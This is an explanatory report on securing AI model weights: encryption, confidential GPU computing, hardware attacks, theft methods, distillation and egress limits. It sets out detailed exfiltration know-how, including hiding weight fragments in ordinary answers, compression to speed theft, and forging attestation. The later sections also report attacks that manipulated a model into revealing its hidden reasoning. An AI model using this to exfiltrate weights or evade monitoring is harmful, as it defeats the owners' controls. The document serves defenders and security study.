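But an intruder who can run programs on the node meets every condition in the policy. At 12.5 GB/s, they can read and decrypt the whole model in 160 seconds. Reducing the credential's lifetime from an hour to five minutes wouldn't prevent this, and the node would keep renewing the credential anyway. A short lifetime mainly stops an intruder from using the credential after losing access to the node.

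Revoking the credential doesn't invalidate keys the service has already issued. The 412 data keys take up 13 KB, small enough to stay under almost any limit on outgoing traffic. A thief could send out the keys first and get the ciphertext later from somewhere less well guarded, such as a backup. Encrypted copies therefore still need their own access rules.

The owner can reduce the risk by allowing the node to unwrap keys only for the first ten minutes after a planned start. Someone who breaks into the node later cannot use it to unwrap keys, though the weights are still in GPU memory. Some key services also require attestation (signed evidence of the machine's hardware and software) before they release a key.

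### The warnings of December 2026

Envelope encryption relies on ciphers that nobody knows how to break. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency announced that AI companies had told the government about new findings that make some of today's cryptography less secure. It called the threat significant, but also wrote in a joint statement that day with the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

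Reuters couldn't reconcile the two statements, according to iTnews' *Tech vendor coalition sounds encryption alarm*. The statements would be consistent if the new attacks greatly reduce the work of breaking a key but still need enormous computing power. The agencies haven't explained the apparent conflict.

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing a piece of software won't remove them. The companies wrote that the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards, public-key methods that the US standards agency NIST selected to withstand quantum computers. The companies didn't name any algorithm and are keeping their methods secret, so outsiders can't check how serious the problem is.

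Most of the clues point to elliptic curves, which many public-key systems use. The private key is a number n, and the public key is the point reached by adding a fixed starting point to itself n times. Computing the public key from n is easy, but recovering n takes about 2¹²⁸ steps with the best published method on a 256-bit curve. The two most common 256-bit curves are P-256 and Curve25519.

According to *Prince* (Constantin, 2026), the NSA's guidance tells operators to look for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, along with some other public-key methods. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography libraries, concluded that P-256 and Curve25519 are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that the attack probably runs on ordinary computers. The list alone is weak evidence for this, because the NSA may partly be enforcing old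 rules. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), none of the listed methods were approved for national security systems in the first place.

Other evidence supports Valsorda's reading. Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting the P-256 keys of certificate authorities, which sign the certificates that prove websites' identities. Google didn't explain why it had singled out P-256, as Martin notes in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate* (2026). According to Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026), Mozilla, which makes Firefox, hasn't seen the findings but understands that attacks with ordinary computers have advanced substantially.

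The most specific claim comes from an unnamed source. According to Head Topics' *NSA warns AI discoveries threaten encryption, urges shift to post-quantum cryptography*, NBC News reported that unreleased research had sharply shortened the time attackers would need to be able to break P-256 and Curve25519.

It is less clear whether the findings affect RSA, an older public-key method. NBC's source said they don't, and the Financial Times reported the same, according to The Standard's *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption*. But Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that RSA is affected too. As of 5 December, the 256-bit curves are the most likely candidates, but neither the agencies nor the two AI companies have confirmed them.

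Separately, Anthropic had published four papers on 30 November about lattices, the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. One paper describes a quantum algorithm that beats earlier methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses. Anthropic wrote in its announcement, reprinted in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, that the results have no practical consequences today but lower its long-term confidence in the type of lattice that both standards use. A group of more than 20 outside cryptographers still recommended continuing the move to the new standards.

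### What the warnings mean for encrypted weights

None of these statements or reports suggests that AES is broken. The recommended move to post-quantum standards also suggests that AES is not the concern, because those standards replace public-key methods and would not fix a weak AES. Quantum computers threaten AES-256 far less than they threaten RSA or elliptic curves, because the best known quantum attack on it would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps.

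The shards on disk are therefore probably as safe as before, provided that the key service also wraps the data keys with AES, as most do. The risk is in the public-key methods around them:

| Use | Typical method | If 256-bit curves become breakable |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting shards | AES-256-GCM | No change |
| Wrapping data keys in a key service | AES | No change |
| Wrapping data keys with a public key | RSA or elliptic curves | Copies wrapped with the weak curves become readable |
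| Agreeing on a key for a network connection | Curve25519 or P-256 | Recorded traffic becomes readable |
| Signing certificates, credentials and manifests | RSA or elliptic curves | Attackers can forge signatures made with the weak curves |

Forged signatures become a danger only once an attack works. An attacker could then impersonate the key service, or forge a workload identity and request keys as if they were a serving node. Replacing the signing keys before then prevents this. Infobae reports that BleepingComputer found certificates that depend on P-256 keys on ChatGPT's website and Anthropic's API. This finding concerns public services and is not evidence of how the companies protect weights internally.

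Network traffic is different, because an attacker can record it now and decrypt it later. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available".

When a node connects to the object store, the two machines use a public-key method to agree on a temporary AES key, which then encrypts the traffic. An eavesdropper who records the connection and later breaks the key agreement gets that AES key. With server-side encryption, the store decrypts the shards before sending them, so the eavesdropper gets readable weights. The eavesdropper would still need the data keys to read the weights if the shards were encrypted client-side.

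The key service usually sends the data keys to the node over the network. A thief with the encrypted shards from a stolen backup and a recording of that connection could decrypt the whole model if a quantum computer later broke the connection's encryption. Loading 2 TB of weights may take 150 parallel connections, each with its own temporary key, so a thief who recorded that traffic instead would have to break all 150 keys to get the whole model. The connection to the key service should therefore get post-quantum protection first.

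Google recommends the hybrid method X25519MLKEM768 for websites, and it would also work here. It combines a key agreement on Curve25519 with one based on ML-KEM, so an attacker has to break both. It adds a little over 2 KB to each connection, which is negligible next to a 4.86 GB shard. If Curve25519 turns out to be weak, the protection will depend on ML-KEM alone, but that would still be much better than using only Curve25519.

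Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned, starting with critical systems. Neither this move nor re-encrypting the shards will protect traffic that somebody has already recorded, because the recording still has the old encryption. How much that matters depends on how soon quantum attacks become practical. A stolen model could save a thief most of the cost of training if they can decrypt it next year, but it will probably have little commercial value in ten years.

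## Protecting weights while a GPU is using them

Encryption protects the shards only until a serving node decrypts them. A GPU needs the actual values to do ordinary multiplication, so the weights stay in its memory as plaintext (unencrypted data) for as long as the model runs.

Several people may be able to reach the weights while a GPU is using them. A server's administrator can read the host memory that the weights pass through, or use the driver to copy them out of the GPU. On a rented machine, whoever controls the hypervisor, the program that divides a physical server into virtual machines, can do the same. Someone inside the data centre could also tap the PCIe link between the processor and the GPU. Jain and colleagues cite research in which a passive recording of PCIe traffic was enough to rebuild a neural network exactly. They also cite an attack that used a modified driver to copy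 GPU memory through the link's idle capacity without interrupting the model.

### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing runs a program inside a trusted execution environment, a processor mode that isolates its memory from the machine's operator and other software. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs can be part of such an environment. Take a server with Intel processors and eight B300 GPUs. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, observed 267 GiB of memory on each B300, which makes 2.29 TB in total. The trillion-parameter model fits, with about 290 GB left for users' requests. It would start like this:

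1. The host starts a confidential virtual machine. Intel's TDX technology encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has, and detects changes to it.
2. The GPUs start in confidential mode, in which a firewall in each GPU blocks outside access to its memory. The virtual machine agrees on a session key with each GPU.
3. The virtual machine asks the key management service for the data keys. The service answers with a fresh random number.
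4. The processor signs a report containing digests of the software that the virtual machine started with, the random number, and a public key that the virtual machine has just generated. Each GPU signs a report on its own firmware and mode. These reports are the attestation.
5. The service checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and the digests against a list of approved software. The random number rules out an old report that somebody has sent again.
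6. If everything matches, the service unwraps the data keys and encrypts them with the virtual machine's public key. The host passes the message on but can't read it.
7. The virtual machine downloads the shards and decrypts them in its protected memory. The GPUs can't read that memory directly, so the driver encrypts the weights again with the session keys and puts them in a shared buffer. Each GPU fetches its part and decrypts it.
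8. The GPUs compute on the plaintext weights. They encrypt the data they send each other over NVLink.
9. When the virtual machine shuts down, the processor discards its memory key. The GPUs wipe their memory before another virtual machine can use them.

Accounts differ on whether the weights in GPU memory are encrypted during step 8. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that they are. Yin and Wang, and Jain and colleagues, describe only access control, and they are probably right, because Asad and Grunseid's own list of encrypted paths covers the PCIe link, the command channel and NVLink, but not GPU memory. Someone who could read the memory chips directly would therefore find plaintext. Reading the chips is difficult because they share a package with the GPU and don't sit in slots like ordinary memory modules.

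### What the owner still has to trust

The owner no longer has to trust the hypervisor or the cloud provider's administrators, but still depends on Intel's and Nvidia's chips, firmware and signing keys. The owner also has to trust whoever maintains the list of approved software, since that person could get the decryption keys by adding a malicious build to the list.

All the software inside the virtual machine can also read the weights. Attestation shows which inference engine started, but not whether it has a security hole. An intruder who takes over the engine through a malicious request can read whatever the engine reads. Like encryption at rest, confidential computing doesn't protect the weights on a node compromised this way, because the intruder is inside the protected area. The owner can make such a break-in less likely by leaving remote login, debugging tools and other unnecessary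 programs out of the virtual machine.

Using several GPUs on a B300 server also means relying on Fabric Manager, a program on the host that decides which GPUs can exchange data. Yin and Wang found that a virtual machine can check whether its connections are healthy, but can't verify the Fabric Manager program or the routes it has set. A bug on the host also kept them from running programs on all eight GPUs together, although Nvidia lists that configuration as supported.

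The protected area also ends at the server or rack. A server with eight of the smaller B200 GPUs has 1.46 TB of usable GPU memory, so the 2 TB model would need two servers. Jain and colleagues note that GPU confidential computing doesn't encrypt the network between racks. The owner's software would have to encrypt that traffic, especially if the nodes load weights from each other.

### The cost in throughput

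Confidential mode barely slows the calculations. Yin and Wang measured 99.8% of normal speed for large matrix multiplications on a B300. The cost comes from communication between the processor and the GPU and, with several GPUs, from encrypting NVLink traffic. It depends heavily on the software:

| Test | Software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| 229-billion-parameter model, four B200s (Asad and Grunseid) | tuned | 1.5% |
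| Same model, eight B200s (Asad and Grunseid) | tuned | 2.8–3.6% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, one B200 (Asad and Grunseid) | standard | 34–39% |
| 27-billion-parameter model, one B300 (Yin and Wang) | standard | 21% |
| Same model, one B300 (Yin and Wang) | one setting changed | 9% |
| Training, eight B200s (Asad and Grunseid) | not compared | 10–13% |

The setting in Yin and Wang's test was asynchronous scheduling, which lets vLLM copy the results of one step out of the GPU while it prepares the next. In confidential mode these copies wait for each other, so the overlap brings no benefit and managing it takes time. Turning the feature off raised throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second. Yin and Wang put the remaining slowdown at about 1%, but they compare it with an ordinary server that also has the feature turned off. An owner would leave it on there and get 4,522 tokens a second,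 so the real loss is 9%.

The two teams disagree about what slows the standard software. Asad and Grunseid blame the encrypted command channel. Sending one instruction to a B200 takes 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. They estimate that vLLM sends about 185 instructions per step of text generation, which adds 2.3 milliseconds to a 4.5-millisecond step. Recording a whole step and submitting it as one instruction avoids most of this delay, and in a synthetic test it cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

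Yin and Wang traced almost the entire slowdown on their machine to 1,138 small copies of data to the GPU, each of which took 1.4 milliseconds instead of 0.03. They ruled out the time spent sending instructions as the cause. The two studies used different software versions and GPUs, so both explanations may be right for their own setups.

A loss of a few percent is realistic for a well-tuned service, but not for every workload. In Asad and Grunseid's tests on eight GPUs, the loss reached 14% when answers were only 256 tokens long. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work for Phala, two companies in the confidential computing business. Most of the B300 results come from single runs.

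### The cost in loading time

Step 7 is much slower than an ordinary copy. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured 11.3 GB/s from host memory to the GPU in confidential mode, compared with 55.5 GB/s without it. At 11.3 GB/s, copying each GPU's 250 GB share of the model takes 22 seconds. Asad and Grunseid report 10 GB/s in one test and 3.5 GB/s in another. At 3.5 GB/s, the copy would take 71 seconds. Both times are shorter than the 160-second transfer over a 100 Gbit/s network, so a streaming loader could hide the extra time.

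Standard loaders are far slower than this. vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds to put a 59 GiB model into one confidential B300, and would need two and a half hours for 2 TB at that rate. Yin and Wang cut the 287 seconds to 8.4 by preparing several encrypted channels in advance and using them in parallel. In their abstract, they call the difference a "34x model-load slowdown", but both loaders ran in confidential mode, so the figure measures the speedup from the better loader, not the slowdown from confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long attestation and starting the virtual machine take, so the full effect on a cold start is unclear.

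### Attacks on trusted execution environments

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the confidential computing features of current Intel and AMD servers. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) says the attacker needs control of the operating system's kernel and physical access to fit a small device between a memory module and its slot. The device costs under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

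The researchers extracted secret keys from the protected environments, in some cases including the attestation keys of fully updated machines. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also breaks Nvidia's GPU attestation, because it relies on the confidential virtual machine. This undermines step 5, because someone with a stolen attestation key can sign a report that an unprotected machine is protected, and the key service will send that machine the data keys.

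*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and a related attack, Battering RAM, to the way processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can learn from repetitions without breaking the cipher. Fixing this requires new processor hardware.

The manufacturers don't consider it their job to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps to the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. But AMD sometimes fixes flaws it considers out of scope. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware updates from December 2025 for another attack that needs physical access.

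For now, the defence is to keep attackers away from the machines, and *TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centres are more resistant to physical attacks. This weakens one of the main arguments for confidential computing, because an owner who didn't want to trust the cloud provider now has to trust its guards and technicians. The owner can also have the key service accept only specific machines in known buildings, so that it rejects a key stolen from a server the attacker bought.

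Attacks that need only software are more worrying for rented machines, because the attacker doesn't have to enter the building. Two appeared in 2026, both against AMD processors:

- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. The secret is fixed in the chip, so a firmware update can't replace it after a theft.
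- Fabricked gives a malicious cloud host full access to the memory of a confidential virtual machine and lets it forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports that it worked every time.

Neither attack applies directly to the Intel server in the example. But both show that a valid attestation report is strong evidence but not proof, and that the key service should stop accepting a type of processor when researchers break its security.

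### Hiding the layout of weights in GPU memory

CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues published in June 2026, is meant to make a copy of GPU memory useless without encrypting the memory. It is designed to defend against an attacker that can record PCIe traffic or copy raw GPU memory but can't control the server that runs the model. The attacker may be another customer's machine, another GPU on the same network, or a person with access to the hardware.

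Such an attacker normally benefits from the orderly way in which inference engines store weights. Each tensor occupies neighbouring stretches of memory, and the layers follow each other in the order of the model. CloakLM disrupts this in three ways:

- It sends meaningless traffic over the PCIe link, which slows an attacker who is copying memory through it.
- It loads the layers in random order.
- It scatters each tensor over GPU memory in pages of 2 MB. The GPU keeps a table that translates the addresses a program uses into physical locations, so the engine still finds every weight. CloakLM can reshuffle the pages while the model runs.

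In tests, CloakLM reduced the share of address ranges stored in neighbouring pages from over 90% to about 2%. Jain and colleagues then tried to rebuild models from copied memory by testing possible orders of its pieces. Without CloakLM, they recovered up to 11 GB of weights in about eight hours. With it, they couldn't recover even 64 MB in that time. Those 64 MB fill 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders.

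However, an attacker may not have to try all those orders, because each page still contains about a million readable weights, and patterns in them might show which pages belong together. A fine-tuned model would probably be the easiest target, because its pages closely resemble those of the public model it came from. Jain and colleagues didn't test this kind of attack, and they acknowledge that determined attackers may get around the defence.

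The PCIe test is weaker evidence because the team simulated the recording in software and used a small image classifier. After shuffling, the accuracy of the reconstructed classifier fell from about 90% to 50%, which is no better than guessing between two classes. The extra traffic also raised the time to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than 8 minutes, but that is still short for an attacker who has weeks.

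Jain and colleagues measured no slowdown in individual steps of text generation. Loading took 9.1 seconds longer for an 8-billion-parameter model and 35.5 seconds longer for one with 30 billion. At that rate, the trillion-parameter model would take about 19 extra minutes to load, nearly all of it because of the meaningless traffic. Shuffling the pages took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. The researchers call this negligible if it happens once every 1,000 steps, but if a step takes 20 milliseconds, a 1.5-second pause would add 7 to 8% to the running time. Frequent reshuffling therefore adds little delay only if later shuffles are faster than the first. All the tests used L40S GPUs, which are much smaller than a B300.

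An attacker who controls the server can read the address table and put the pages back in order, or request the weights from the engine. CloakLM therefore makes most sense inside a confidential virtual machine, where it would protect against someone who reads the GPU's memory chips directly. In that setup, the owner should leave out the meaningless traffic, because confidential mode already encrypts the PCIe link and adds overhead to each transfer.

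### Hardware built to hold weights

Gekker and colleagues argue that today's trusted execution environments were not designed for sustained attacks by the most capable states. These environments depend on dozens of hardware and software components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. Their July 2026 agenda proposes a secure weight module, a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the computing with them.

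The module would have no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions. It would accept a user's input and return an answer, but would have no command for reading out a weight. The weights would be held in a write-once store with fixed connections to the computing circuits, and a separate monitor would check for invalid operations. If someone tried to open the case, the module would erase its secrets.

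This resembles the hardware security modules that guard encryption keys, but those contain simple chips, while a weight module needs the computing power of a full GPU. Even if each module had as much memory as a B300, the 2 TB model would need at least seven, with protected links between them. The agenda cites estimates of 18 months to 4 years for developing the tamper resistance alone and describes the full device as several years away.

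| Protection | Status in December 2026 | Intended to stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU confidential computing | On sale | Hypervisor and cloud administrators | Flaws in the serving software, physical attacks |
| CloakLM | Research prototype | Someone with a raw copy of memory or PCIe traffic | Anyone who controls the server |
| Secure weight module | Proposal | States with physical access | Imitation of the model from its answers |

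Even a perfect module would have to return outputs, and a competitor can train another model on them. Gekker and colleagues call this an open problem. Their suggestions include returning less detailed outputs, adding noise and watching for suspicious patterns of queries.

### Computing on encrypted weights

In principle, a GPU could use weights without decrypting them. Fully homomorphic encryption allows additions and multiplications on encrypted numbers, and decrypting the result gives approximately the same answer as an ordinary calculation. But each encrypted number is part of a very large polynomial, so even a simple multiplication requires a huge amount of computation.

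*THOR* (Moon, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) took more than ten minutes on one GPU to run a single pass through BERT-base, a language model with 110 million parameters. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters for each piece of text, about 290 times as many. At the same speed per parameter, one pass would take about two days, and a hundredfold speedup would still leave it at half an hour.

THOR also encrypts only the user's text and leaves the weights readable. Encrypting both would take even longer. In a mixture-of-experts model, encryption would hide which parameters a piece of text needs, so the GPU would have to compute with all trillion of them every time unless the system revealed which ones were needed.

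## How weights can be stolen, and what slows a thief

A thief needs only one readable copy of a model and has many ways to reach one. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists, and listed 38 ways to get at model weights. Its researchers sorted them into nine categories:

| Category (number of methods) | An example RAND gives | Where it could reach the weights |
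|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | For years, clients of the spyware company NSO Group could run malware on any iPhone | Serving nodes, engineers' devices |
| Compromising credentials (4) | Companies accidentally left dozens of AWS administrator keys in public software packages | Object store, model registry |
| Undermining access control (4) | The SolarWinds attackers forged login tokens for Microsoft's cloud | Key management service, object store |
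| Bypassing the main defences (3) | In 2023, Microsoft exposed 38 TB of confidential data through one overly broad access token | Backups, old checkpoints |
| Attacks specific to AI (5) | The LeftoverLocals flaw let one program read data that another had left in a GPU | GPU memory, inference engine |
| Unusual access to data or networks (3) | Seventeen families of malware used USB devices to reach computers with no network connection | Isolated training clusters, network links |
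| Physical access (7) | Attackers posing as janitors installed devices that recorded keystrokes at a London bank | Drives and servers |
| Supply chain (3) | A common Linux remote-login tool contained a malicious backdoor, discovered in 2024 | Software on any machine that handles weights |
| Human intelligence (5) | US authorities arrested two Navy sailors in 2023 over military secrets sent to China for bribes | Whatever the person may access |

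None of these examples is a theft of model weights. Most come from banks, governments and ordinary technology companies, and LeftoverLocals was a flaw that researchers found, not a known attack. The examples show that these methods work, but not that they would work against a well-defended AI company.

RAND also asked the experts to rate how likely each method was to succeed for five classes of attacker. The ratings assume an average technology company with only commonplace security, so attackers should be less likely to succeed against an AI company with better defences. Eight methods are probably feasible only for the two most capable classes. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking but agreed much less about physical access, supply chains and spying.

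They did agree that insiders are a serious risk. RAND notes that a recruiter can pretend to be anyone, which makes recruiting insiders easier than many people think. An employee who would never help a foreign government might help someone who claims to want AI companies to be more open.

### Leaks on the public record

RAND counts one known leak of a leading model's weights, and arguably a second. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and by March someone had posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral AI appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

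In both leaks, the developers had handed out copies of the weights and somebody passed them on, so no break-in at the developer was needed. Encrypting the developer's own object store would not have helped, because the recipients needed readable files.

There appears to have been no publicly confirmed theft of a leading model's secret weights since then. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* describes the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which exposed internal datasets and user credentials, but doesn't report stolen weights. The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are vulnerable to state-backed hackers. It did not report a theft, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

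The short list of known leaks is weak evidence that theft is rare. Both cases became public because somebody published the weights, which a spy agency or a competitor would have no reason to do. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Theft and distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, on the answers. This doesn't involve taking any weights, though news reports often describe it as stealing a model. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, lists distillation separately from industrial espionage and notes that many companies use it with permission, for example to make smaller versions of their own models.

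The dispute is about distillation without permission. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) described Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions. Anthropic considered this a breach of its terms of service. If the average answer was 4 KB of text, the companies received about 64 GB, or about 3% of the size of the 2 TB model.

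OpenAI reported a similar campaign in July 2026. The operators wanted the model's hidden reasoning, the intermediate steps it works through before answering. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI linked more than 15,000 users to the campaign and attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* states that the operators manipulated the model into revealing its reasoning but didn't compromise a database.

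These accounts come from the companies that sell the teacher models. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. The article also describes a newer claim that Moonshot and DeepSeek relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train their latest models. That claim rests largely on anonymous sources, and nobody has published logs or training data that would confirm it.

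Interconnects' *The distillation panic* argues that distillation is standard industry practice and that using closed models for it has always been a grey area. Its author works on the Olmo models, which are themselves partly distilled from closed models, so he has both a stake in the question and first-hand knowledge of the practice.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities. A student model trained on the original's outputs learns only what its training examples cover, and its developer still has to pay for a base model and further training. According to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), previous attempts to distil a model's abilities through queries typically produced much weaker models.

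Hidden reasoning may narrow that gap, although OpenAI's evidence is mixed. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained one copy of a student model on the teacher's exact reasoning and another on the summaries that users normally get. The first copy usually did better after initial training, but after additional training it was ahead only when it could use the most computing power tested.

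Both methods can produce a powerful model without the original's safeguards, but stopping them requires different defences. A limit on outgoing data does little against distillation, because the model's answers are the product that customers pay for. Companies instead ban accounts and make the model's hidden reasoning harder to extract. In OpenAI's own test, reported in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, one type of extraction attack succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

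Model extraction, which falls between theft and distillation, uses a model's answers to calculate some of its actual weights. RAND cites researchers who recovered the vocabulary tables of several OpenAI models through ordinary paid access. In Kimi K3, the equivalent table is about 0.04% of the weights. When RAND asked experts about extracting a whole model, their answers ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

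### Why size helps the defender

Model weights are much harder to move than most secrets because they are so large. A password fits in a text message, and an engineer can remember the main features of a model's architecture, but the 2 TB model is 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Sending it takes 16,000 seconds, or 4.4 hours, at 1 Gbit/s (10⁹ bits per second), and 18.5 days at 10 Mbit/s.

| Speed | 4-bit version, 0.5 TB | 16-bit weights, 2 TB | Full checkpoint, 14 TB |
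|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 40 seconds | 160 seconds | 19 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 1.1 hours | 4.4 hours | 31 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 4.6 days | 18.5 days | 130 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 46 days | 185 days | 3.5 years |

A long transfer gives the defender more chances to notice it, and makes it more likely that a software update, a restart or a changed password will cut off the intruder's access before the transfer finishes.

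The size of model weights helps protect them from theft, but the keys that decrypt them are only a few kilobytes. Side-channel attacks infer data from a machine's power use, sounds or radio emissions. According to RAND, many experts think these attacks are far too slow to extract a whole model, but they can extract an encryption key.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

An egress limit caps the amount of data that can leave a network. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the output of language models, gives the basic argument. If only 10 GB leaves a data centre, an attacker can't have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used. Monitoring software, by contrast, only helps if it detects the theft.

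*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out such a limit for companies that need protection against the most capable states. The weights stay in an enclave, a closely guarded part of the network, and hardware limits the speed of every connection out of it, so an intruder who controls a server's software can't raise the limit. The standard assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and calls for other controls when it isn't.

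*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) names Anthropic as a company that uses egress limits, but doesn't give its rate. OpenAI reportedly blocks unapproved external connections, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats*. Such a rule restricts where data can go rather than how much can leave, so a company can combine it with an egress limit.

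How tight the limit can be depends on how much text the service normally sends. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user receives 10 pages of text a day, or about 30 KB. With 100 million users, the service sends 3 TB a day, which is more than the 2 TB model. If the company set a single limit of 3 TB a day on all its traffic, a thief who could use all of it would have the model in 16 hours.

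A separate limit on each replica works better. If fifty replicas share the load equally, each sends 60 GB a day, or 5.6 Mbit/s on average. With the limit set at that average, a thief who controls one replica would need at least 33 days to copy the model, and the replica's users would get no answers during that time. A thief who could use only a tenth of the replica's traffic would need 11 months. In practice, the limit has to be above the average to allow for peaks in traffic, so the theft could take less time. A thief who controls all fifty replicas can also take a different part of the model from each.

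Compressing the answers before they leave the enclave allows a lower limit on outgoing data without reducing service. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* notes that text compresses very well, while weights generally compress less well. It also proposes a stricter design, in which the most capable model answers only short questions from a weaker model outside, and the weaker model writes the full text. Only a few bits per question need to leave the inner enclave, but the outer model is easier to steal.

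*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* recommends requiring every outgoing message to match an incoming request, so that a compromised server can't start sending data by itself. The provider can also check a sample of outgoing answers against what the model would have produced, which leaves less room for hidden data.

Egress limits have several weak points:

- **Insiders.** The owner sometimes has to send a new version to another data centre, which would take 33 days at 5.6 Mbit/s. There has to be a faster route for this, and an employee who can use it or change the limit can get around the protection. These actions should need a second person's approval.
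- **Physical removal.** A portable drive can hold the 2 TB model, and at 1 GB/s the copy takes 33 minutes. No network limit applies to a drive in somebody's pocket. The owner needs locked racks, disabled ports, and a rule that old drives never leave the building intact.
- **Services that send a lot of data.** Brown and colleagues assume that a user who watches 30 minutes of generated video a day receives about 1.2 GB. For 100 million users, that is 116 PB a day, or 58,000 times the size of the model.
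- **Copies elsewhere.** The limit protects only the weights behind it, not a forgotten backup in another account.

For services that produce images or video, Brown and colleagues suggest putting the language model on separate servers from the media systems. The language model then sends those systems only short instructions, so that connection can have a low limit. The media model's weights would still be behind a fast link.

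### How compression could speed up a theft

A thief can also compress the file. AI companies need their compressed models to run quickly, but a thief can accept more damage to the model and repair some of it later with further training on their own machines. Brown and colleagues, from the University of Pennsylvania, Georgia Tech and the Center for AI Safety, tested how small a model can get this way and estimated how much time a thief would save.

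In their scenario, the attacker already controls a server with unencrypted weights but isn't physically there. The defender inspects all outgoing traffic, so the attacker has to hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers to accounts that they control. The number of days this takes is:

```
T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)
```

- M is the size of the model in bits.
- c is the compressed size as a fraction of the original. At c = 1/32, the file is 32 times smaller.
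- E is the number of bits that the service sends to each user per day.
- N is the number of accounts that the attacker uses per day.
- s is the fraction of each answer that can carry hidden data.

The numerator is the amount of data to steal, and the denominator is the amount stolen each day. Brown and colleagues use a model with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits, so M = 2.88 × 10¹³ bits. For a text-only service, they set E to 240,000 bits, N to 200,000 accounts and s to 0.1. The attacker then gets 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 × 10⁹ bits, or 600 MB, a day.

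Without compression, T is 2.88 × 10¹³ / (4.8 × 10⁹) = 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. At c = 1/32, it is 188 days.

They also assume a fixed probability p that the defender discovers the theft on any given day. The attacker succeeds only by staying undetected for all T days, which has a probability of (1 − p)ᵀ. With p = 0.1%, the chance of success is 0.25% without compression (0.999⁶⁰⁰⁰) and 83% with it (0.999¹⁸⁸). For the 2 TB model, the same assumptions give a 3.6% chance over 3,333 days without compression and a 90% chance over 104 days with it.

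The kind of service matters even more than compression. The formula gives these times for the four kinds that Brown and colleagues consider:

| What users receive | Data per user per day | Time without compression | Time at c = 1/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 30 KB | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 1.5 MB | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, images and voice | 30 MB | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
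| Text, images, voice and video | 1.2 GB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

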